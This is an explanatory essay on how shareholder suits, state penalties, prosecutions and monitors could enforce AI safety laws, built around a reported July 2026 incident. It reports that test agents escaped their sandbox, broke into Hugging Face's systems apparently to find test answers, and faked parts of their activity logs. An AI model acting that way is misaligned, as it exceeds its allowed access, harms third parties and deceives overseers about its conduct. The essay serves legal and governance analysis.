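# Civil, criminal and monitorship sanctions for AI safety compliance: how they work and what they change

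## The safety duties, the possible sanctions and how a sanction is meant to work

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that place safety duties on these companies. Safety compliance means doing what those laws, or a company's own published safety framework, requires to prevent serious harm from its AI systems. When a company falls short, its shareholders can sue the directors, a state can seek a fine or a court order, prosecutors can bring charges, and a settlement can place an outside monitor in the company to check its reforms. Courts and regulators have decades of experience with these sanctions in aviation, banking and food safety, but very little with AI developers. A well-documented incident in July 2026 is an example of the kind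 of failure the duties are meant to prevent.

### The Hugging Face incident

That month, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. Developers run such tests to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it needs before release. OpenAI meant the agents being tested (programs in which an AI model works through a task with little human direction) to stay in an isolated environment. They got out, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to do this. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 of them joined the attack.

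The known damage was small. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and OpenAI said its customers' data and services were unaffected. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible, and reported it to law enforcement. On July 21, OpenAI said the agents were its own. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His view has some legal weight because several possible sanctions depend on what people inside the company knew or intended.

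OpenAI investigated with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike. It also let in three researchers from two nonprofits, METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises and that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* says that OpenAI dictated the terms and confined the inquiry to the single week of the attack. The investigators give a longer period, June 26 to July 13, but it still leaves out the first weeks of unauthorised activity, which began in May. A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded answers from OpenAI,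 according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general served a subpoena on September 30.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is fairly frank about the human mistakes involved. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not grasp what those signs meant, and the tests resumed. OpenAI already had monitoring software that checks a model's written reasoning for misconduct, but nobody had extended it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version in use by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company called the episode a "warning shot" and has since made such monitoring compulsory for tests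 in which its more capable models use software tools. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

The decisions at issue were ordinary. Someone could have switched on an existing monitor, passed a warning to the right person, or put the tests on hold until somebody understood the warning. A sanction for safety compliance has to change decisions like these weeks or months before anyone outside the company knows there is anything to punish.

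### What the law required in July 2026

Of the three American state laws, only California's was in force. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must:

- write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including risk from its own internal use of a model;
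- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use;
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about these matters, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith;
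- give safety staff an anonymous channel for warnings, and share those warnings with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

Catastrophic risk here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control.

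SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to ten topics in a framework and then follow it, but sets no standard for how secure a test environment must be. The company's own words become enforceable, though a developer with a vague framework has little to breach. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It largely follows California's model, but Pozza, Scott and White highlight two differences in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*: developers must disclose incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The department may also pass incident reports to the attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *NY Overhauls Transparency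 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, days before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law will require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, which neither California nor New York requires. Whistleblower protection and a duty to file disclosures with the state start in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). As in California, only the state attorney general can enforce the law.

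Congress had not enacted an equivalent federal law by the time of the incident. The July 2026 LessWrong essay *Congress moves at tech pace* says that one bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override the state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. It also raises the concern that a court could strike down the bill's federal duties but leave its ban on state rules in place.

The EU AI Act has a broader reach on paper. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. These duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could fine model providers only from August 2026. OpenAI informed the AI Office of the Hugging Face incident, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI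 Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. It is unclear whether the Act required OpenAI to do so. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and an internal model that OpenAI had no plans to release was behind most of the attack, but a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the incident

Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a legal analysis for Lawfare, that a cyberattack by 700 unsupervised agents is arguably not a critical safety incident under California's list. New York and Illinois define the term identically, so their laws would have the same gap.

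Three of the definition's four branches require actual harm: death or bodily injury after someone gains access to a model's internal parameters, death or bodily injury from loss of control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. Nobody was hurt and the financial loss was limited, so these three do not apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

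Arnold and Llerena found every condition open to doubt. The agents had bypassed restrictions and used stolen information to complete their task, which might count as deception, but in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had hidden their actions. The condition about test design was arguably met, because the test measured hacking skill and was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk looked hardest to establish, because a data breach with limited losses is far less severe than fifty casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

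Later evidence has strengthened the case for reporting. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the METR investigation found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much more like deception of the developer. OpenAI now describes the incident as evidence that loss of control is possible. A prosecutor would still have to connect the incident to harm on the scale the statute requires. But a company deciding within 15 days whether to report has only the early facts, and on those facts a lawyer could reasonably have advised that it had no duty to report.

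This matters even though OpenAI went public the day after it connected its agents to the breach, because Hugging Face had already announced an attack and the warning signs of late May had reached no outside authority. Even a mandatory report would have contained only the date, the reason the incident qualified, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what the public still needed to know in July, including how hard the test environment was to escape, whether similar incidents had happened before, and how long detection took. They would extend reporting to unexpected behaviour and security failures before harm occurs, and give agencies the power to demand details. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident had it become law.

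SB 53 imposes other duties besides reporting. A developer that broke its own framework, or misled the public about following it, would be liable whether or not the incident met the definition of a reportable one. But the Attorney General would first have to learn of the breach, and incident reports are one of the main ways to do so.

### The possible sanctions

The table sets out the main routes in simplified form, and some of its terms need defining. A derivative suit is one a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers. Bad faith means knowingly failing to do one's duty, a much more serious fault than carelessness. In a deferred or non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors suspend or forgo charges while the company pays, cooperates and reforms.

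| Sanction | Who brings it | Against whom | What they must prove | Who pays | What the court can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative suit over failed oversight | A shareholder | Directors or officers | Bad faith | The defendants, in practice often their insurer | Damages, which go to the company |
| Damages suit | The person or business harmed | Usually the company | Harm and its cause, plus carelessness unless strict liability applies | The company or its insurer | Damages, sometimes an injunction |
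| Civil penalty or injunction | A state attorney general or regulator | Usually the company | A breach of the law, on the balance of probabilities | The company | A penalty, repayment of profits, changes in practice |
| Prosecution of the company | Prosecutors | The company | A crime committed on its behalf, beyond reasonable doubt | The company | A fine, compensation, probation |
| Prosecution of an executive | Prosecutors | The individual | Usually knowledge or intent; under some US safety statutes, only the power to prevent the violation | The executive | Prison or a fine |
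| Monitor | Prosecutors or a regulator, often through a settlement | The company | Often nothing at trial, because the company settles | The company | Access for an outsider who checks reforms and reports on them |

Two of these routes are already in use against OpenAI. California sued the company over the incident in November 2026, seeking penalties and changes in its practices. In a separate case about harm to ChatGPT users, Florida has combined a civil suit with a criminal investigation, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

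### When a sanction deters

The standard account of deterrence comes from economics, where Gary Becker gave it a mathematical form in 1968. A company that weighs only money will comply if the sanction it expects is larger than what it gains from the breach:

*p* × *S* > *G*

Here *p* is the probability of the sanction, *S* its size and *G* the gain. Suppose a developer can save $50 million by skipping a fix to the containment of its test environment, and the chance of a sanction is 10 percent. A $200 million fine has an expected cost of only $20 million, so skipping the fix is still profitable. To deter the developer, the sanction has to exceed $500 million ($50 million divided by 0.10).

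The 10 percent is the product of several chances, for example a 50 percent chance that an authority learns of the breach, a 40 percent chance that it then sues, and a 50 percent chance that it wins (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10). A reporting rule that made discovery certain would double the overall probability to 20 percent and halve the necessary sanction to $250 million. The wording of an incident definition therefore matters a great deal to deterrence, because the size of the fine is irrelevant if the breach is never discovered.

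The incentive to comply depends on how much compliance lowers the probability of a sanction. If a developer that installs the fix would still face a 4 percent risk of the same sanction, because its agents might escape anyway or a court might err, then the fix lowers the risk by only 6 percentage points. The smallest sanction that would make the fix worthwhile rises from $500 million to about $833 million. If careful and careless companies are about equally likely to be sanctioned, the sanction gives neither much reason to be careful.

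The gain, *G*, also needs adjusting. A breach can hurt the company that commits it, and expected losses of this kind reduce *G*. OpenAI reports significant cost and delay to its research after the incident, including a voluntary pause in some training. Competition can increase *G*, because if the fix would delay a model by a month, the lost lead over rivals may be worth far more than the engineering cost. These quantities are hard to estimate from outside, so the formula is more useful for showing whether a rule strengthens or weakens the incentive to comply than for setting a fine.

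### The person who decides is not the company that pays

The condition treats the company as a single decision-maker, but a manager or executive decides to skip the fix and the company pays the sanction, ultimately at its shareholders' expense. Suppose the sanction in the example is $600 million and the probability of paying it is 10 percent. The company's expected cost is then $60 million, more than the $50 million it saves by skipping the fix, so it should comply. But an executive who owns 0.01 percent of the shares may stand to receive a $200,000 bonus if the model ships on time. Her share of the sanction is $60,000, so her expected loss is $6,000, and she gains by skipping the fix even though the company loses. If the sanction comes years later, she may also have sold her shares and left.

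Companies can narrow this gap themselves. A board that fears a $600 million penalty can tie bonuses to safety, take back past pay, or dismiss the people responsible. How much a corporate fine affects individuals therefore depends on whether the board learns who decided what and is willing to act. The OpenAI case suggests that this can be difficult even with goodwill. The team that saw the signs in May was separate from the leaders who responded in July, and no one seems to have both understood the danger and chosen to go ahead.

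SB 53 penalises the developer, not its individual managers. California's suit over the incident likewise names two organisations, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, plus 100 unnamed defendants whom the state may identify later. In the case about ChatGPT users, however, the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for what the complaint calls "reckless and willful conduct".

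### A company punished for what it finds may stop looking

Authorities outside a frontier developer can see very little of what happens during its tests, so much of the evidence for any sanction has to come from the company's own monitoring. The company decides how thorough that monitoring is. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report arises only when a company carries out a risk assessment, and no rule sets a minimum for that assessment, the company has a reason to skip it or do it less rigorously. SB 53 is open to this objection because it requires a developer to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, which leaves a developer that makes few assessments with little to report.

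The California suit shows how the problem could arise. The complaint alleges, Xinhua reports, that OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 occasions on which agents under test had escaped its control, but had made only 27 of them public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state would answer that it objects to misleading statements and unsafe testing, though no court has yet ruled on either. Still, a rival developer could respond to the case either by publishing every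 incident it finds or by making sure that it finds fewer.

Larger sanctions give a company more reason to prevent failures, but they can also discourage it from looking for them. Suppose that better monitoring would raise the chance of a $600 million sanction from 10 to 30 percent, because it creates records that investigators can later obtain. Monitoring then adds $120 million to the company's expected costs, on top of the price of the monitoring itself. Raising the sanction to $1.2 billion would strengthen the reason to install the containment fix, but it would also double that added cost to $240 million.

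Legislators can weaken the link between looking for incidents and being punished for them. They can require a minimum of testing and monitoring, so that not looking is itself a violation, or reduce the sanction for a company that reports promptly. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies submit some reports in anonymous and aggregated form. Whistleblowers, and the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028, can provide information that depends less on the company's willingness to search. Monitoring also has a benefit to the developer apart from any legal one, since it can stop an incident before it becomes a breach of somebody else's systems. In the invented example, a company that cared only about money would choose to monitor only if that benefit were worth more than $120 million plus the cost of the monitoring.

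## Shareholder suits over failed oversight

Delaware law requires a company's directors and officers to try in good faith to set up a reporting system and respond to the warnings it produces. Lawyers call this oversight duty the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case. Almost all the leading American AI developers are Delaware corporations, according to Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, so the duty applies to their directors and officers wherever the companies are based. A shareholder can enforce it through a derivative suit, but such a suit doesn't compensate people harmed by an AI system.

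Unlike SB 53's penalty, an oversight claim targets individuals, but the shareholder has to show bad faith, which makes it far harder to win.

### The two routes to liability

Caremark was a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million to resolve charges over illegal payments to doctors. Its shareholders sued the directors, and the parties settled. Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company disputes, approved the settlement and used his opinion to explain that directors must make a good-faith attempt to ensure that information about legal compliance reaches them. He also wrote that an oversight claim is "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment, as Ervine quotes in *Duty of Oversight* (2026).

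The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in Stone v. Ritter (2006). It held that directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one but consciously ignore its warnings, which courts call red flags. Either way, they must have known that they were not doing their job. The defendants were directors of AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The directors won because the bank had a compliance programme that reported to the board and the plaintiffs could not identify a warning the board had ignored.

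The court classed the breach as disloyalty rather than carelessness. A company's charter can free directors from damages for careless decisions but not for disloyal ones.

Directors can avoid liability even when their company's reporting system works very badly. General Motors' directors relied on a system that failed for five years to alert them to deadly ignition-switch defects. The Delaware Supreme Court still upheld the dismissal of the shareholders' suit in 2016, the Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog reports.

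### How the Blue Bell suit survived

Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), a food-safety case, is the best-known oversight claim to survive a motion to dismiss. In early 2015, a listeria outbreak in ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. The company recalled all its products, closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. Jack Marchand, a shareholder, sued the directors and two executives.

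A plaintiff in a derivative suit must plead specific facts, but cannot make the company hand over evidence until the complaint survives a motion to dismiss. Shareholders get around this by asking to inspect the company's books and records before they sue, as the plaintiff did in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. According to VanHofwegen's summary of the case, management had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, but Marchand said the board's minutes for that year never mentioned them. Management had given the board only the favourable news about food safety.

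A claim for failed oversight belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. A shareholder must either demand that the board sue or show that such a demand would be futile. Most plaintiffs argue futility, because a court will usually respect a board's refusal. Under the current test, which dates from 2021, the court asks whether each director gained personally from the alleged wrong, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacks independence from someone who gained from it or faces such liability. If at least half the directors meet any of these conditions, the shareholder can sue without making a demand.

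To pursue his claim against the executives, Marchand needed to raise doubt about the independence of one more director. The Supreme Court found reason to doubt the independence of W.J. Rankin, a retired manager who owed his long career to the family that ran the company. The family had also supported a fundraising campaign that led a college to name a building after him. For the oversight claim, whether asking the board to sue would be futile depended largely on the merits, because if most directors probably breached their duty, they can hardly decide impartially whether to sue themselves.

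On a motion to dismiss, the court assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they support the claim. The directors pointed to sanitation manuals, outside audits and compliance with government food rules. According to Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, this did not persuade the court because the board had no food safety committee and no process for receiving regular safety reports, and its minutes showed no discussion of repeated positive tests. The manuals and audits were management's, not the board's. The court explained that a board has wide discretion over the design of its own oversight system but must "make a good faith effort — i.e., try" to have one, as quoted in Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation* (2019).

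**Settlement.** Once a complaint survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiff can demand emails and question witnesses, and the defendants have a strong reason to settle. Blue Bell first appointed a special litigation committee, a group of directors that investigates such claims and decides whether the company should pursue them. The case settled in 2020 for $60 million, and no court found that the directors had breached their duty. Most of the modern case law likewise consists of rulings on whether a complaint alleged enough to proceed.

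Courts also let several later claims proceed. The Stanford post describes one against directors of AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor whose subsidiary ran an illegal business repackaging cancer drugs. The board had ignored warnings for years, and the company paid $885 million in criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Court of Chancery let a claim over sexual misconduct proceed against a company's directors and chief executive.

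### Delaware's 2025 limits on records requests

Marchand's case depended on Blue Bell's minutes, and Delaware has since narrowed the range of company records a shareholder can ask to see. The state enacted the change, Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), on March 25, 2025, after several companies had left for other states or threatened to.

Even before SB 21, a shareholder who wanted to inspect a company's books to investigate wrongdoing had to show a credible basis for suspecting it. A pending investigation or lawsuit by someone else was not enough without further evidence (Morris James, 2022). Under that rule, California's suit against OpenAI would not by itself have entitled a shareholder to inspect the company's books.

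SB 21 added a list of the documents a shareholder can normally obtain. The list covers formal records such as the charter, board and committee minutes, papers given to the directors, and recent financial statements, but not emails or chat messages between staff. A court can order the company to produce more only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential.

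These limits would have made little difference to Marchand, because he relied on what the board's minutes left out, and shareholders can still obtain minutes. They would also make little difference in a suit over an AI developer whose directors never receive a paper about the containment of its test environments. They matter more for a claim against an executive. The warning signs that an OpenAI team noticed in May 2026 would probably appear in messages and incident tickets below board level, which a shareholder now has great difficulty obtaining before filing suit.

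The better-known part of SB 21 covers transactions in which directors or controlling shareholders have a conflict of interest. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld that part in February 2026, as Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) reports. Those provisions have little bearing on safety oversight, where the usual complaint is that directors did nothing.

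### Officers, and directors who respond badly

Until 2023 it was uncertain whether officers (the executives who run a company day to day) owed an oversight duty. McDonald's shareholders alleged in a lawsuit that the company had tolerated sexual harassment for years. One defendant, David Fairhurst, had been head of human resources and had himself harassed employees. In January 2023 the Court of Chancery ruled that officers owe the duty too, and that the shareholders had stated a claim against him.

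An officer's oversight duty generally covers their own area of responsibility, though a chief executive's covers the whole company. At an AI developer, the head of security would have to make a good-faith effort to learn about security failures and report serious warnings to superiors. The Stanford post applies the same reasoning to a chief technology officer who designs a system that rewrites its own code. A claim against an officer still has to pass the demand stage. If most directors face no serious claim themselves and are independent of the officer, the board keeps control of the suit and can decide not to bring it.

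In a second ruling in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, however, Laster (2023) dismissed the claim against the company's directors. He accepted that they had seen red flags. Workers had filed a wave of complaints and gone on strike in ten cities, a senator had written to the company, and the board's audit committee had learned of Fairhurst's conduct. But the board engaged with the problem during 2019, when the company hired consultants, rewrote its policies and introduced new training. Laster noted that a weak or even grossly negligent response would not amount to bad faith.

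Suppose an AI developer's directors learn in September that agents have repeatedly escaped from the company's test environment. They commission an outside review, which is superficial, and in December the agents break into a hospital's network. The directors would probably avoid liability under this ruling. If they had read the September report and let testing continue without asking any questions, they would be much more exposed. The oversight duty depends mostly on whether directors responded, which a court can judge far more easily than whether they responded well.

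### Why SolarWinds' directors were not liable

SolarWinds sold software for managing computer networks. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in one of its updates and used it to enter the systems of thousands of customers, including several federal agencies. Shareholders alleged that SolarWinds' board did not discuss cybersecurity in the two years before the attack and ignored warnings of weak defences.

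The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in September 2022, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in May 2023 (SC Media, 2023). The board had at least a minimal system for reporting risks through its committees. More importantly, the shareholders had not credibly alleged that the company broke positive law, meaning a statute or regulation. The Court of Chancery reasoned that, without such a law, deciding how much to spend on stopping outside criminals is a business risk judgment for the board.

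The distinction exists because directors may take large risks with the company's money but may not choose to have it break the law, however profitable that would be. Judges who already know how a risk turned out are badly placed to decide that taking it was unreasonable. The court left open whether ignoring a business risk could ever be bad enough to make directors liable without a legal violation, but no Delaware decision had held directors liable on that basis, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chancery Court Addresses Board Responsibility Under Caremark for Cybersecurity Risk* (2022) notes.

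SolarWinds would be a strong precedent in favor of an AI company's directors if outsiders stole a model. It fits less well when the company's own agents attack someone else, as in the Hugging Face incident, because the company is then the source of the intrusion rather than its victim. Even then, a plaintiff would have to identify a law that the company broke. Computer crime statutes generally require intent, and by OpenAI's account nobody there intended the attack.

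### Whether the AI safety laws fill the gap

A developer that breaks a duty under SB 53 or its counterparts, for example by departing from its own published framework, has violated positive law. SolarWinds' shareholders had no such violation to point to. The Stanford post's main practical point is that lawyers at these companies should present control over self-improving systems to the board as a matter of legal compliance rather than operational efficiency.

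The argument is sound but limited, because the statutes cover less than the phrase "AI safety" suggests. SB 53 sets no standard for test environments, so if a developer's framework doesn't cover them either, an escape may violate neither the statute nor the framework. The violation must also be connected to the harm, and shareholders cannot easily blame a disastrous escape on a late quarterly summary. As the Stanford post itself acknowledges, a failure to report to California does not automatically amount to bad faith by the directors under Delaware law.

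The statutes may have more effect on a board that breaks them deliberately. Suppose a developer's framework promises a containment check before every cyber evaluation, the check costs $5 million, and the maximum penalty for skipping it is $1 million. A company that cared only about money would skip the check, but directors who approved that decision would have knowingly caused the company to break the law. Delaware law treats this as a separate kind of disloyalty, which lawyers call the Massey theory after a coal company. So even if the penalty is too small to deter the company, its directors could face a much larger personal claim if a shareholder could prove what they knew.

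### Whether safety is mission-critical at an AI developer

Since Marchand, courts have expected more of boards when a risk is "mission-critical", but they have not defined the term precisely. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* draws some patterns from the cases. The clearest cases involve compliance with laws that govern a company's core business, where a failure could stop it from operating, such as food safety at an ice cream maker. AmerisourceBergen shows that a company with several lines of business can also have mission-critical risks, which matters for Google's parent Alphabet and for Meta.

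There is a good case for putting AI safety in this category at a company that does little except build and sell frontier models. A serious failure can halt the business, and OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident. According to the Stanford post, a flaw in a self-improving system could also spread through every product built on it. But Marchand concerned an immediate physical danger under an established regulatory regime, and Delaware courts have not automatically extended its reasoning to software.

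A plaintiff who wins this argument could still lose the case. Cybersecurity was plainly central to SolarWinds, and its directors still won. Establishing that a risk is central makes it easier to infer bad faith from a board's total inaction, but the plaintiff must still show the inaction. A well-run company can easily prevent that inference by giving a committee responsibility for safety and recording what it discusses.

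OpenAI has such a committee. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The group welcomes this but argues that the events around the Hugging Face incident cast doubt on the committee's independence. A plaintiff could argue that the committee monitored releases but neglected internal testing, during which the agents escaped. The General Motors and SolarWinds rulings suggest that a court would treat this as a flaw in an existing system. Because the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group, a plaintiff might also ask what information reached the Group's own directors.

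### What would count as a red flag

A red flag supports an oversight claim only if the defendant knew of it and consciously ignored it. No public evidence shows that OpenAI's directors knew of the signs its team saw in May 2026, and the leaders who dealt with the related problem in July did not understand those signs. That may have been careless, but misunderstanding a warning is different from consciously ignoring it. An oversight claim over the July attack therefore looks weak on the evidence available so far.

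A claim over the next attack could be stronger, because the directors now know that agents can escape and what the early signs look like. However, when the Court of Chancery dismissed a second suit against Boeing's directors in August 2026, it required a warning sign, or red flag, to be "sufficiently similar" to the later failure, as Ervine reports. Evidence that agents had bypassed network controls would probably meet that test if agents later attacked a company through the internet, but a general paper on the dangers of advanced AI probably would not.

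The safety statutes will also give directors more warnings, through the staff concerns that SB 53 makes developers pass on and through Illinois's outside audits. Auditors' warnings have supported an oversight claim before. In 2020, the Court of Chancery let a suit proceed against directors of the vehicle company Kandi Technologies, who had failed to act on repeated warnings about its accounts. A director who has received a critical safety audit will find it hard to claim ignorance later.

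This could give directors a reason to prefer not to be told about problems, just as fines can discourage a company from monitoring itself. The oversight duty offers some protection, because a board that arranges to hear nothing risks liability for having no reporting system. The August 2026 ruling also helps. The plaintiffs had treated almost every report on manufacturing risk as another ignored warning, but the court refused to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty. A board can therefore ask for detailed safety reports without each one automatically becoming grounds for a suit, though it must act if it learns from a report that AI agents are escaping.

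### Two accounts of how AI changes the duty

The legal scholar Pierluigi Matera argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that AI changes the evidence but not the standard of liability. Many companies now use AI to detect fraud, spot security threats and sort complaints, so a model may determine which problems the directors ever see. If the model misses a problem, no warning reaches the directors, so they have not ignored one. But they may be liable if they learn that the model is failing and keep relying on it.

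Matera's *Algorithmic Oversight* uses the term "second-order red flags" for signs that a monitoring system is failing. They include a fall in a model's accuracy, a suspiciously steady alert rate, and whistleblower complaints about things the system missed. The idea applies well to frontier developers because they use AI models to monitor other AI models. In the Hugging Face incident, agents reportedly faked parts of their activity logs. Directors who learned that their company's logs were unreliable, but accepted later safety reports based on the same logs, would have ignored a second-order red flag.

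The Stanford post makes a bolder argument about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system changes its own code or training so that later versions are better at changing themselves. If nobody keeps permanent logs or approves the changes, people may soon be unable to reconstruct what the system did or why. The post argues that this loss of control is a design choice, because companies skip monitoring to save money. That deliberate decision is easier to characterise as bad faith than an accident.

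The last step in that argument is weak because directors often make deliberate decisions to save money, and under the business judgment rule, courts defer to those decisions if they are honest and informed. SolarWinds' board could also have spent more on security. To show bad faith, a plaintiff would need evidence that the directors knew they were failing in a duty, not merely that they knew monitoring was expensive. The post concedes much of this when it says that a claim would be strongest if advisers had told the directors that a particular design would make the system impossible to monitor, and the directors had approved it without asking for controls.

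The post also suggests that a medium-sized logistics company with a self-rewriting routing program might make a cleaner test case than a frontier laboratory. This seems inconsistent with its own reading of SolarWinds. Such a company would fall below SB 53's computing threshold, so a plaintiff could not use that law. A bad routing program also looks much like an ordinary business risk. A plaintiff would have a stronger case against a frontier developer that knowingly breached its published framework.

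No Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim based on AI risk by May 2026, as Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis report in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (2026). Shareholders have begun to bring derivative suits involving AI, but these concern copyright. One, filed in April 2026, names Adobe's chief executive and 13 other current and former directors and officers over the company's use of copyrighted works, according to The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026). Another, filed on June 30, names directors and officers of Microsoft. Because copyright is positive law, these plaintiffs avoid one obstacle that a safety claim would face. But a copyright ruling would do little to clarify what a board must do to keep a model under control.

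### Who could bring a suit

Shareholders in private companies can also bring these suits. Blue Bell was privately held, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. In general, the plaintiff must have owned shares when the alleged wrong occurred and must keep them during the suit. An employee who holds only unexercised options does not qualify, nor does a member of the public worried about a model.

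In a private AI company, the shareholders who qualify to sue often have little wish to. Large investors can press management privately, and a public fight over safety could reduce the value of their shares. Employees who own stock may fear for their careers. Private companies also commonly ask shareholders to sign away their inspection rights, and those who do lose the usual source of evidence.

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a private company can sue to enforce this duty only if they together own at least 2 percent of its shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. For a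 company worth $1 trillion, a listing would reduce the required stake from $20 billion to $2 million.

The threshold applies to claims under the balancing duty, not to ordinary oversight claims, so a holder with a few shares should be able to sue over a failure to monitor compliance with SB 53. Defendants could still argue that a complaint about too little attention to public safety is really a balancing claim. Only shareholders can bring either kind of claim. Delaware law expressly provides that directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit.

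A stock listing would also bring in thousands of new shareholders and the law firms that look for plaintiffs among them. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft already face the risk of such suits. New shareholders could sue only over conduct after they bought their shares, so a listing would do little to expose earlier safety decisions to lawsuits.

A company can reduce its exposure to these suits by incorporating elsewhere. Since 2025, Texas has allowed listed companies to set a minimum shareholding of up to 3 percent for bringing a derivative suit. Tesla adopted the full 3 percent in May 2025. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3 percent stake would be worth $30 billion. Few investors apart from founders and very large funds could assemble that much, so the threshold would shut out nearly everyone who might plausibly sue over safety.

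### Whether these suits change what companies do

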